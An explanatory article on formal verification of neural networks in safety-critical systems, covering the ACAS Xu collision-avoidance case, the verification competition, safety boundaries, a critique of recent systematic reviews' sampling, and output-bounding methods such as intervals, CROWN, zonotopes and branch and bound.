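# Formal verification and safety boundaries for machine learning in safety-critical systems: what the systematic reviews show

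## What does it mean to verify a machine-learning component?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. Engineers have long applied it to aircraft software and processor designs. More recently, researchers have extended it to neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from a programmer's instructions.

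Verification matters most in safety-critical systems, where a failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists flight controls, anti-lock brakes, reactor shutdown systems and chemical plant process controls as examples. Standards for the most critical parts require failure rates below 10⁻⁹. By comparison, an image classifier that gets 5 percent of a standard benchmark wrong counts as excellent.

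### Why ordinary software is easier to check

Aircraft software starts as a list of requirements. Programmers write code to satisfy each one, and a reviewer can identify the lines that do so. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, describe how the avionics industry verifies this code under DO-178C, the international standard for airborne software. For some functions, engineers write a contract that states what must be true before the function runs and what must be true afterward, and a solver completes 95 percent of the resulting proofs automatically. A tool called Astrée scans whole programs of a few million lines for errors such as numeric overflow or a read past the end of an array, and raises very few false alarms.

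A trained network's code is short, little more than a loop that multiplies, adds and moves on to the next layer. The usual tools could check that loop without showing whether the network turns an aircraft the right way, because the behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numerical weights. A training algorithm adjusted those weights until the errors on its examples became small. No single weight implements a requirement, so a reviewer cannot point to the part of the network that meets it. Training is also highly non-deterministic, as Urban and Miné point out, which conflicts with the predictability and traceability that safety standards require.

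In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) observe that engineers mostly turn to machine learning where they cannot write a complete specification. They study a network that finds the runway in a camera image during landing, a task that is hard to specify because nobody can define a runway in terms of pixels. Engineers can still state partial requirements on the network's inputs and outputs, and then treat the network as a mathematical function.

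### The query and its three answers

That function, f, takes a list of numbers and returns another. Each layer receives the numbers v from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them, adds constants, and applies a simple non-linear operation. The most common such operation is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise:

next v = ReLU(Wv + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

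Here W holds the weights and b the constants. Two ReLUs are enough to build the absolute value function, since ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|.

Now let X be the input region, the set of inputs that a claim covers, and let P be the property, the condition that the output must meet. The verification query is:

for all x in X, does P(f(x)) hold?

As Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, verifiers search for a counterexample, which is an x in X for which P(f(x)) fails. The answer is "violated" if the verifier finds one, "proved" if it can show that none exists, and "unknown" if it runs out of time or its method is too coarse to decide.

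All three appear in the study that set the pattern for the field. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's designers had trained 45 small networks, under 3 megabytes in total, to replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs. It takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and returns a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

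One property concerned a near head-on encounter. The other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and flying towards one's own, with both moving at roughly 300 metres per second. The network must never advise "clear of conflict" there, and Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks they tried it on. Another property restricted the advisories that could follow a "weak left" when the vertical separation was large. The solver found a counterexample, which confirmed a discrepancy with the lookup table that simulations had also shown. The solver timed out on a property that covered nearly every possible position of the other aircraft.

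A counterexample can result from an unnecessarily strict property rather than a fault in the network. Katz and colleagues also required that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. They found violations in 35 networks, but report that the behaviour later turned out to be acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory.

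VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, awards 10 points for a correct "proved" or "violated", nothing for "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong answer, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The winning tool returned 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples on the 3,373 problems of the main track, leaving about 200 unresolved. Outsiders can easily check a counterexample by running the input through the network, as the organisers did for each one submitted. The proofs came with no comparable way to check them. Ladner and colleagues say that proofs a second program could check are a longer-term goal.

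Researchers have studied local robustness more than any other property. A classifier is locally robust at an input x₀ if it gives the same answer for every x within a small distance ε of x₀. Distance usually means the largest change in any single input value, so for an image, ε limits how much each pixel may change. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests local robustness in networks that recognise German road signs, and Katz and colleagues tested it in ACAS Xu. In one of the five flight situations they tried, no change of up to 0.025 in each of the network's input values could alter the advisory, but at 0.05 the solver found a change that did. Such a proof covers only the neighbourhood of one input.

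### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves or disproves the property. Safety engineers can work with an incomplete tool, which sometimes returns "unknown", but an unsound tool is of little use to them because it may report a property as proved when the component has a fault.

Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete because they use an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every real behaviour and possibly some impossible ones. For example, if the input x to the absolute-value network ranges from −1 to 1, the reachable set, meaning all the outputs that can occur, runs from 0 to 1. A crude analysis bounds each ReLU separately. Each can take any value from 0 to 1, so the analysis bounds their sum between 0 and 2, which ignores the fact that the two ReLUs are never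 positive together. This bound is enough to prove that the output stays below 3, but not that it stays below 1.5, so the verifier returns "unknown" for the second property even though it is true.

A complete verifier must keep refining its analysis until it can decide whether the property holds. For ReLU networks this exact problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired part of the original proof and showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single layer.

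Even if a verification method is sound, the program that implements it may contain bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked its counterexample. Arithmetic can also undermine soundness. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, the new version of the standard language for writing queries, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) note that networks run in finite-precision arithmetic, while solvers often treat the same numbers as exact. Katz and colleagues took steps to limit rounding error in their own solver but acknowledged that they could not guarantee soundness.

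### Why a million passed tests are not a proof

A test checks one input, and an input region usually contains infinitely many. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and three ReLUs:

f(x) = [ReLU(x − a) − 2·ReLU(x − a − w) + ReLU(x − a − 2w)] / w

If a = 0.5000002 and w = 0.0000003, the output is zero everywhere except between 0.5000002 and 0.5000008, where it climbs to 1 and drops back. The property to verify is that the output stays below 0.5. A tester who tries a million evenly spaced inputs (0.000001, 0.000002 and so on up to 1) sees only zeros, because the spike fits between two neighbouring test points. A million random inputs would still miss the violation about 74 percent of the time. A verifier that analyses the formula finds the violation immediately.

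The spike is artificial, and training would rarely produce one so steep. With more inputs, however, tests can miss even a fault that isn't steep. A million tests spread evenly over the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network allow only about 16 settings for each input. The tested distances are then about 4,000 feet apart, so the grid can miss the head-on region described above, which is 300 feet deep. The developers of the earlier, table-based system had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues judged that too few to rule out faults in the continuous networks.

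Recorded data become sparse in the same way. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) divided the operating range of a related system, which advises climbs and descents, into cells. They used 100 steps for relative altitude, 32 for each of the two aircraft's vertical speeds and 60 for the time to closest approach, which makes about 6.1 million cells. Their 1.97 million rows of data could fill at most a third of these, and they stress that a data point in a cell does not guarantee correct behaviour throughout it.

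Testing can support a statistical claim. If a million random tests all pass, and the tests resemble real use, then the failure rate is probably below about three in a million. Supporting a rate of one in a billion the same way takes around three billion tests, all passing. A proof doesn't depend on the number of tests, but it requires a precise statement of where the claim applies.

### Loops and boundaries

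The ACAS Xu properties are open-loop, meaning they concern the network alone, one input and one output at a time. In flight, an advisory turns the aircraft, which changes the distance and angles that the network receives as its next inputs. A closed-loop analysis combines the network with a model of the physical system it steers and follows both over time. Katz and colleagues left to future work the question of whether an aircraft that follows the advisories avoids the collision.

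Any such safety claim holds within some limit, here called a safety boundary. The literature describes three kinds of boundary, each in different terms.

An input region is a set of limits on the numbers that enter the network. In the head-on encounter, for example, the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, the angles fall within a narrow range, and each aircraft flies at or above a minimum speed.

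A set of safe states is a limit on the physical system. Consider a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v, at a distance d, with brakes that can slow it by at most a. It can stop in time only if d is at least v²/(2a). At 20 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, it needs 40 metres. A car 30 metres away has not crashed, but it is already outside the safe set because braking can no longer prevent a crash. Verification must therefore prove that no state in the set is itself a violation and that the controller never carries the system out of the set. A VNN-COMP benchmark called cersyve includes both conditions. It combines the controller and the physics into a single network, so that an ordinary verifier can check the conditions over a whole bounded range of states.

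An operational design domain specifies the weather, speeds, places and sensor conditions under which a system is meant to work. The National Academies' example is "daytime driving on dry freeways". The term comes from automated driving, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has since adapted it for machine learning in aircraft. Safety in one domain does not guarantee safety in a similar one. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) gives the example of a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather but may not be safe on city streets or in a storm.

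A system's operational design domain is sometimes nearly the same as the input region used in a proof about its network. The domain that Stefani and colleagues use, for example, is a short list of numerical ranges, almost the same ranges that the network receives as input. The two differ when the input comes from a camera, because nobody can write "dry freeway in daylight" as a range of pixel values. Dario and colleagues report that limits on a system's operating conditions do not always match limits on the data a network receives. A proof over an input region therefore covers the operational design domain only if someone can also show that the conditions in the domain produce inputs in that region.

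Research on these problems is spread over many conferences and journals, and systematic literature reviews try to gather it. Reviewers set their questions, databases, search terms and selection rules in advance and report them so that others can repeat the review. For example, *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) covers 46 empirical studies published between 2020 and June 2025, selected from searches of four digital libraries.

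## What have the systematic reviews counted, and how far can the counts be trusted?

Newcomb and Ochoa asked three questions: which formal methods researchers use to make machine learning safe, and how these methods improve on testing; in which applications the methods have succeeded; and what gaps remain. Their answers depend on how they chose the 46 studies in their sample.

### From 916 hits to 46 studies

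Searches of the four libraries (IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library, ScienceDirect and Springer) returned 916 papers. Newcomb and Ochoa read the titles and abstracts and kept original empirical work in English from conferences, workshops or journals. Of the 46 papers they kept, 22 came from Springer, 11 from IEEE, 8 from ACM and 5 from ScienceDirect.

They then assigned each study to one of eight categories. The table below shows how many studies they describe under each heading and how many of those came from Springer.

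| Category | What the studies do | Studies | From Springer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability and over-approximation | Bound the set of outputs a network can produce | 12 | 9 |
| SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solving and abstraction refinement | Turn the network and the property into logical formulas and search for a counterexample | 11 | 7 |
| Model checking | Explore the states of a simplified model of the system | 9 | 4 |
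| Runtime verification | Check the system while it operates | 7 | 1 |
| Integer and mixed-integer linear programming | Turn the network and the property into linear constraints, with whole-number variables for the choices | 4 | 1 |
| Shielding | Replace unsafe actions that a learning agent proposes | 1 | 0 |
| Control barrier functions | Score each state and keep the score from falling below zero | 1 | 0 |
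| Risk verification | Bound, from recorded runs, how bad the worst runs are likely to be | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 46 | 22 |

Reachability and SMT solving make up half the sample, but they are the two most common methods only because of the studies from Springer. Among the 24 studies from the other three libraries, runtime verification is the most common with six, followed by model checking with five, SMT solving with four, and reachability and linear programming with three each. Some of this difference is to be expected, because Springer publishes the proceedings of Computer Aided Verification (CAV), a conference where many solver developers present their work, but the search procedure probably added to it.

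### How the search shaped the sample

A paper had to match at least one term from each of five groups:

- a kind of machine learning, such as "neural network" or "reinforcement learning"
- a formal method, such as "formal verification", "model checking" or "runtime verification"
- "testing" or "traditional verification"
- "safety", "safe" or "quality"
- "safety-critical", "mission-critical" or a similar phrase

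The third group comes from a template that Newcomb and Ochoa followed, in which reviewers name the alternative they are comparing against. Newcomb and Ochoa acknowledge that this group excluded papers that use none of its terms. Their plan lists "static analysis" as a synonym for formal methods, but the final search string omits it.

Springer's library returned 705 papers for this string, far more than the others. To reduce the number, Newcomb and Ochoa kept only papers with "formal", "temporal logic", "verification", "model checking" or "runtime" in the title. This removed 570 papers before anyone had read an abstract, leaving 135. The filter excluded any Springer paper with "shielding" or "reachability" in its title but none of the five terms. It could also have removed papers with "verifying" in the title instead of "verification", unless Springer's search engine treats the two words as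 the same. *Reluplex*, the 2017 study of ACAS Xu, has "verifying" in its full title, though it was too old for this review anyway.

ScienceDirect accepts only eight logical connectors per query, so Newcomb and Ochoa split their search string in two. One half paired neural networks with "formal methods" or "formal verification", and the other paired reinforcement learning, language models and transformers with "model checking" or "runtime verification". A paper that applied temporal logic to a neural network could match the original string but neither half, so the search could miss it.

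After the search, Newcomb and Ochoa removed papers that mention neither "formal verification" nor "formal methods", papers on cybersecurity, and papers on autonomous systems in general. They also excluded work that had not passed peer review, including anything available only on a preprint server such as arXiv.

One way to test the result is to look for papers that specialists rely on. In their description of the standard query language, Roy and colleagues cite three that fall within the review's dates:

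- Beta-CROWN, a 2021 method for bounding network outputs, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS
- Marabou 2.0, a 2024 version of a widely used solver, presented at CAV
- a 2024 NeurIPS paper on provably safe neural network controllers

None of these is among the 46 studies, although five of the 46 ran the Marabou solver and another ran α,β-CROWN, the tool built around Beta-CROWN. The sample therefore includes studies that used these tools but omits major papers by the tools' developers.

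The choice of libraries does not fully explain the omissions. None of the four publishers produces the NeurIPS proceedings, but the ACM library catalogues them, and Roy and colleagues' reference to Beta-CROWN has the kind of identifier that library assigns. The required search words are a more likely cause, because someone writing about how to compute tighter bounds would compare the method with other verifiers and have little reason to mention testing. Marabou 2.0 is a Springer publication with "formal" in its title, so it would have passed the title filter and must have been missed or excluded at another step. Newcomb and Ochoa give no counts for the steps between 916 papers and 46, so readers cannot tell which step it was.

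The search could not have found some other papers. In their report on the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on training networks to be easier to verify, which appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal that none of the four publishers produces. The two literatures do overlap. The same report cites one of the 46 studies, about a network that monitors the condition of aircraft equipment.

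### One reader or two

Selection also depends on who reads the abstracts. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) provide a rare measurement of this in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*. Two of them independently judged 1,463 papers against the same written criteria. Both rejected 1,000 and both accepted 163, but they disagreed about the other 300. After discussion they accepted 86 of the disputed papers, about a third of the 249 accepted at that stage.

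Either reader working alone would therefore have produced a noticeably different list. The contribution statement in Newcomb and Ochoa's article credits Newcomb alone with the investigation and data curation, and Ochoa with supervision and reviewing the text. The article describes no second, independent selection. This is common in small reviews and doesn't suggest that any particular choice was wrong, but a second reader might well have changed several of the 46. Such changes could matter a great deal in a category with four studies.

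### What a category of one can mean

Three of the eight categories contain only one study each, but these counts don't show that researchers rarely use shields or control barrier functions, because neither "shield" nor "barrier function" was a search term. The search found a paper on either subject only if the paper also used a term such as "model checking" and mentioned testing. Tambon and colleagues, whose search used different terms and ended in September 2020, cite four papers that use barrier functions to make learning controllers safe.

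The categories also overlap. Newcomb and Ochoa placed each study under the method that fitted best, and they note that two of the model-checking studies also use shields. A study they placed under runtime verification replaces any unsafe action with a randomly chosen safe one, as a shield does. Counting these, at least four of the 46 studies involve shields. One of the linear-programming studies proves safety with a barrier certificate, which is closely related to the control barrier function.

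The low counts suggest a difference in vocabulary. Few papers in these libraries discuss shields or barrier functions and also use the terms of formal verification, testing and safety-critical systems. An engineer who searched the same way would find little of the work on limiting a system's actions during operation, however much of it exists.

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey that appeared in the same month as Newcomb and Ochoa's review, draws partly on other venues. It cites work from the Conference on Robot Learning and two general machine-learning conferences, ICML and ICLR, alongside papers from CAV. A researcher interested in learned robot behaviour would need both kinds of source.

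The counts by year need similar caution because they are too small to establish a trend in either direction. The sample has two studies from 2020, eight from 2021, seven from 2022, sixteen from 2023, five from 2024 and eight from the first half of 2025. Newcomb and Ochoa describe output as steady, but a single conference can create a peak in numbers this small.

### Applications

For their second question, Newcomb and Ochoa sorted the same 46 studies into 18 application areas.

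| Application area | Studies |
|---|---|
| Neural network controllers | 6 |
| Deep neural network controllers | 5 |
| Policies learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) | 5 |
| Networks for perception | 5 |
| Quantized networks, whose numbers are rounded to save memory | 4 |
| Recurrent networks, which carry information from one input to the next | 4 |
| Networks with noisy inputs | 2 |
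| Several learning agents acting together | 2 |
| Convolutional networks, mostly used for images | 2 |
| Networks that label every pixel of an image | 2 |
| Networks that predict a number | 2 |
| One study each: 6G mobile networks, black-box systems, resilience to memory faults, chatbots, sigma-delta networks, federated learning (training spread over many devices), spiking networks | 7 |

Controllers are the largest group, with 11 studies. Most of the rows, however, describe a type of network or a technical problem rather than an application, so the table does not show how much of this work concerns aviation. At least five studies do, each in a different row. They cover the effect of memory faults on a collision-avoidance network, a runtime monitor for a second collision-avoidance system, a learned controller for vertical avoidance manoeuvres, an avionics network whose output should only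 rise or only fall as an input changes, and the aircraft-equipment monitor mentioned above. At least four studies concern road vehicles, also in four different rows.

Newcomb and Ochoa asked where formal methods had been "successfully employed". The table records the kind of system each study examined, and a study could qualify with a simulated example, so the table is best read as a list of subjects studied.

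The evidence that formal methods improve on testing is also weaker than it may appear. Newcomb and Ochoa cite 18 studies for this part of their first question, but what they report is mostly general arguments about the limits of testing. These arguments are sound, but they are not measurements. A direct comparison would apply both approaches to the same system with the same budget and count the faults each finds.

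### Quality scores

Newcomb and Ochoa also scored every study on nine questions, including whether the aims are clear, whether the methods are fully described, and whether others could repeat the work. They gave 0, 0.5 or 1 for each question. Totals ranged from 3.5 to 9, and the most common total was 8, which 15 studies received. They excluded no study for a low score, because they were interested in ideas and research directions.

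One of the nine questions was about whether a study discussed its limitations. Of the 46 studies, only seven did so fully and six in part, and the other 33 scored zero on this question. The question is worth one point, so a study that mentions no limitations can still score 8. A high total therefore indicates that a study is clearly reported, but it is little evidence of whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

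This omission is more serious in safety work than it might be elsewhere, because a reader who wants to rely on a proof needs to know where its input region, property and model of the system stop matching reality. A discussion of limitations would normally include this information.

### The earlier reviews

Earlier reviewers asked broader questions, and formal methods were a small part of what they found. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, worked with Swedish vehicle manufacturers and collected papers by snowballing. They began with 14 papers, followed citations in both directions, and repeated this until they had 64. Snowballing does not depend on search terms, which helps when researchers have not yet settled on a vocabulary, but the choice of starting papers affects which others are found.

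Of the 64 papers in the sample, 29 appeared between 2002 and 2007, mostly about neural networks in adaptive flight controllers, and 25 appeared between 2013 and 2016, mostly about cars. Borg and colleagues concluded that the car industry could learn from aerospace research of a decade earlier. Eight papers proposed formal methods. None of the proposed solutions addressed the difficulty of specifying requirements for learned components or combining them with conventional ones.

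Borg and colleagues also surveyed 49 practitioners in safety-critical industries in the summer of 2017. Robustness was the most pressing concern, which 29 rated extremely important. Among possible solutions, respondents favoured simulated test cases, which 18 rated extremely promising. Only 10 believed their organisation was well prepared to verify machine learning. The researchers recruited respondents through their own network and LinkedIn groups, so the figures cannot represent these industries as a whole.

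In *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, Zhang and Li (2019) conducted what they believed was the first systematic review of the subject. They retrieved 950 papers from six libraries and selected 83, published between 2011 and 2018. They compared this research with the goals of IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems. Researchers had done plenty of work on correctness and fault tolerance but little to ensure repeatability. None of the 83 papers dealt with common cause failure, where a single fault disables several safeguards at once. Zhang and Li considered better interpretability crucial from industry's point of view.

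The review by Tambon and colleagues is the largest of the group. They searched seven databases for work from January 2015 to September 2020 on certifying machine learning, with an emphasis on transport. Google Scholar produced 11,912 of their 13,464 results. Unlike Newcomb and Ochoa, they discarded papers with low quality scores, and they asked some of the original researchers to check the summaries of their work. They ended with 217 papers.

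These papers covered robustness, uncertainty, explainability, verification, safe reinforcement learning and complete certification schemes. Only 14 proposed a complete certification scheme. The main text describes 25 works under formal methods, about one in nine of the total, close to the one in eight that Borg and colleagues found. The test data were also narrow, with only about a fifth of the datasets coming from aviation or driving. Collections of small images, such as the handwritten digits in MNIST, were among the most common.

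Both reviews cover 2020, so their samples for that year can also be compared. Newcomb and Ochoa include two studies from 2020. One is FANNet, a method for measuring how much noise a network tolerates, which Tambon and colleagues also describe. Tambon and colleagues also include NNV, a reachability tool published that year. Newcomb and Ochoa's later sample omits NNV, even though they classify several studies that use the same kind of reachability analysis.

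Another systematic review, by Meyer and Oosthuizen in 2023, covered the verification and validation of physical systems controlled by AI. According to Newcomb and Ochoa, it mainly classifies traditional methods, discusses formal verification briefly, and concludes that systems that keep learning need new approaches.

### Which gaps recur

A sample can be a poor guide to how common a method is and still reveal a real problem, particularly if reviews with different samples report the same one. Scale is one such problem. Three reviews report that the number of cases to examine, or the size of the network, is too large for the available methods to handle. Borg and colleagues drew mainly on papers from 2002 to 2016, Tambon and colleagues on papers from 2015 to 2020, and Newcomb and Ochoa on papers from 2020 to 2025, so no single search string could have produced their agreement.

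Borg and colleagues found no solutions for specification. Tambon and colleagues warn that no one can verify a property without being able to formulate it, and add that only robustness had so far been rigorously defined. Newcomb and Ochoa do not list specification as a gap, probably because of the studies they chose, since an experiment with a verifier cannot begin without a written property. They also leave out interpretability because they ruled explainability out of scope, although all three earlier reviews treat it as a major need.

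Two of the research gaps reported in the 2026 review are smaller than they look. Newcomb and Ochoa report that all but two of the studies they reviewed apply formal methods only after training. But Tambon and colleagues had already described, under robustness, several training procedures derived from formal robustness guarantees. Much of that work appears at machine-learning conferences. Newcomb and Ochoa also call for common benchmarks and metrics so that tools can be compared fairly, but the annual verification competition, which uses shared networks and problems, had already run six times by the end of 2025.

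Reviewers' views on language models have changed with the technology. In 2020, Tambon and colleagues noticed that their sample contained almost no language data and suggested that language processing had few safety-critical uses. In 2026, Newcomb and Ochoa named the verification of large language models as a gap. The one chatbot study in their sample monitors whether a conversation follows a set protocol, but it depends on software that first converts each message into structured data, which general-purpose language models need not produce.

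The table lists the gaps that the reviewers name, beginning with those that recur most often.

| Gap | Named by | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Borg and colleagues; Tambon and colleagues; Newcomb and Ochoa | Input spaces are too large to search, and costs explode as models grow. The 46 recent studies use small or medium-sized networks. |
| Interpretability | Borg and colleagues; Zhang and Li; Tambon and colleagues | Engineers cannot trace a network's decision to a reason, and no general measure shows whether an explanation is faithful. |
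| Combining methods and components | Borg and colleagues; Tambon and colleagues; Newcomb and Ochoa | Researchers study each technique separately. Methods that join offline proofs with monitors or shields need more work. |
| Realistic validation | Tambon and colleagues; Newcomb and Ochoa | Experiments rely on small benchmarks, simple control tasks and standard image collections. |
| Accuracy of abstractions | Tambon and colleagues; Newcomb and Ochoa | A simplified model may omit behaviour of the real system, and experts can disagree about which model describes it best. |
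| Specification | Borg and colleagues; Tambon and colleagues | Engineers lack precise statements of what a learned component should do. |
| Tools and expertise | Borg and colleagues; Newcomb and Ochoa | Tools are immature or poorly connected to common machine-learning software, and they demand specialist knowledge. |
| Repeatability and comparison | Zhang and Li; Newcomb and Ochoa | Few researchers work on repeatable verification, and tools lack common datasets and metrics. |
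| Verification only after training | Newcomb and Ochoa | Results rarely feed back into training. |
| Language models | Newcomb and Ochoa | The available chatbot method needs structured data that many chatbots do not provide. |
| Common cause failure | Zhang and Li | None of the 83 papers examined defences against it. |

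## How can bounds on a network's output be computed for a whole set of inputs?

The largest category in Newcomb and Ochoa's review covers methods that follow a whole set of inputs through a network at once. The verifier computes a set that contains every value the first layer can produce from those inputs, then passes that set to the next layer and repeats the process until it reaches the output. If every point in the final set satisfies the property being verified, so does every output the network can produce from those inputs.

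The idea comes from abstract interpretation, a theory that Cousot and Cousot introduced in the late 1970s for analysing ordinary programs. According to Urban and Miné, the aircraft-software tool Astrée is based on the same theory.

The methods differ mainly in the shape of the sets they use, and the absolute-value network is large enough to compare them:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1

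The real outputs run from 0 to 1, and the property to prove is y ≤ 1.5.

### Intervals

The simplest method keeps one interval for each neuron (a neuron is a single weighted sum together with its ReLU). To carry intervals through a layer, the verifier multiplies each one by its weight, swaps the two ends if the weight is negative, and adds the lower ends and the upper ends separately. The ReLU then replaces any negative end with zero. In the example:

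- x and −x both lie in [−1, 1]
- ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie in [0, 1]
- y lies in [0, 2]

This is the crude bound that leaves y ≤ 1.5 undecided, because separate intervals cannot express the link between the two neurons.

Computing intervals takes little more computation than running the network. Newcomb and Ochoa describe two ways researchers have made the intervals tighter. Meyer (2023) bounds every block of consecutive layers separately and intersects the results, and his method also allows the network's weights to vary within known limits. Hafaiedh and colleagues (2025) run several incomplete verifiers in parallel and intersect their intervals for each neuron. Intersecting is safe because the true value lies in every interval.

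### Linear bounds

A better method expresses each bound as a function of the input, so that related terms can cancel. Suppose the number z entering a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU returns z unchanged, and if u is at most 0, it returns zero. Neither case needs any approximation. The difficult case is an unstable ReLU, where l is negative and u is positive. The graph then has a bend, and the smallest convex shape that contains it is a triangle with three sides:

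ReLU(z) ≥ 0

ReLU(z) ≥ z

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In the example, l is −1 and u is 1 for both neurons, so the upper sides are:

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

The right-hand sides add up to exactly 1, because x cancels. This proves y ≤ 1, and therefore the property.

A widely used method called CROWN extends this to many layers. It works backward from the output, replacing each ReLU with a straight line until only the network's inputs remain. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line wherever a neuron has a positive coefficient and a lower line wherever the coefficient is negative. The verifier then sets each input to whichever end of its range gives the largest result.

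There is a choice of lower lines, because any line αz with α between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU. In the example, this gives:

y ≥ α₁x − α₂x = (α₁ − α₂)x

If the two slopes are equal, the lower bound on y is 0, which is exact. If α₁ is 1 and α₂ is 0, the lower bound is −1, which is valid but much looser. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts a network's weights. Every allowed slope gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any point without affecting soundness.

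CROWN also needs the range [l, u] for each neuron before it can draw the lines. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe the usual order of steps. Their program first runs interval arithmetic to find which neurons are unstable. It then makes a backward pass from each intermediate layer that has unstable neurons, to narrow those neurons' ranges, and finally a backward pass from the output. Narrower ranges leave fewer unstable neurons and make the remaining triangles smaller.

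### Zonotopes and star sets

Other verifiers carry a geometric shape forward through the network. A zonotope consists of a centre plus several fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. Different neurons can share the same multipliers, which preserves the relationships between them. If e₁ stands for x, the two neurons become:

ReLU(x) = 1/4 + e₁/2 + e₂/4

ReLU(−x) = 1/4 − e₁/2 + e₃/4

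The new multipliers e₂ and e₃ cover the approximation error. When the verifier adds the neurons' outputs, e₁ cancels and y = 1/2 + (e₂ + e₃)/4, which lies between 0 and 1. The drawback is that a zonotope encloses the ReLU's graph in a parallelogram with twice the area of the triangle.

A star set also has a centre and vectors, but it allows any linear inequalities on the multipliers, so it can represent the triangle itself. *NNV* (2020), which introduced a verification tool built on star sets, points out that weighted sums and cuts along a plane are easier to compute for stars than for general polyhedra. The verifier can therefore compute the exact outputs by cutting the star where a ReLU bends and treating each piece separately. In the example, one piece has y = −x for negative x and the other has y = x for positive x, which together are exactly the real outputs. However, every unstable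 neuron can cut every existing piece in two.

The approximate method keeps a single star and adds the triangle's inequalities. It still has to find each neuron's range, usually by solving linear programs (optimisation problems with linear constraints). For a zonotope, the verifier can find the range just by adding up absolute values.

| Kind of set | What it keeps | Bounds on y | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
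| Intervals | A separate range for each neuron | 0 to 2 | Little more than running the network |
| Linear bounds | Lines above and below, in terms of the inputs | 0 to 1, with good slopes | Backward passes from many layers |
| Zonotope | Multipliers shared between neurons | 0 to 1 | An extra vector for each unstable ReLU |
| Approximate star set | Shared multipliers with linear constraints | 0 to 1 | Linear programs to find neuron ranges |
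| Exact star sets | Every piece of the real output set | 0 to 1 | Up to twice as many pieces after each unstable ReLU |

A newer shape, the hybrid zonotope, adds on-off variables so that one set can describe all the pieces. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the complexity of these sets grows in proportion to the number of unstable ReLUs. Replacing exact ReLUs with triangles makes the sets simpler but less accurate.

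### Why bounds get looser in deeper networks

Errors made in one layer widen the ranges that enter the next. For example, suppose a second stage takes y and computes |2y − 1| with two more ReLUs, and each later stage does the same with the output of the stage before it. The real output of every stage stays between 0 and 1, but the upper bound from intervals doubles with each stage, from 2 after the first to 1,024 after the tenth.

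Linear bounds avoid this failure when the slopes are equal, because the terms then cancel at every stage. Most networks are less symmetrical, and in those the triangles cause a similar problem. At z = 0 the ReLU returns 0, but the upper line allows values up to −ul/(u − l), which is 0.5 for a range of [−1, 1] and 5 for a range of [−10, 10]. Wide ranges produce tall triangles, which widen the ranges in the next layer and leave more neurons with a range that includes zero.

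### Branch and bound

The verifier can also get tighter bounds by dividing the problem. If it splits the example at x = 0, intervals alone are enough. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1] and ReLU(−x) is always 0, so y is at most 1. By symmetry, the same bound holds in the other half. Every input belongs to one of the halves, so the property holds for all of them.

Branch and bound turns this into a general procedure. The verifier computes a quick bound for the whole problem. If the bound is inconclusive, it splits the problem into parts, bounds each one, and keeps splitting those it cannot decide. It stops when it has proved every part or found a real counterexample.

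*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) works through a small example with two inputs. The first bound suggests a violation, but this is a false alarm, because the output is acceptable when the verifier runs the suspicious input through the network. The verifier splits the problem into two parts and gets a false alarm in each. It then splits both parts again, proves that two of the four new parts contain no violation, gets another false alarm in the third, and finds a real counterexample in the fourth.

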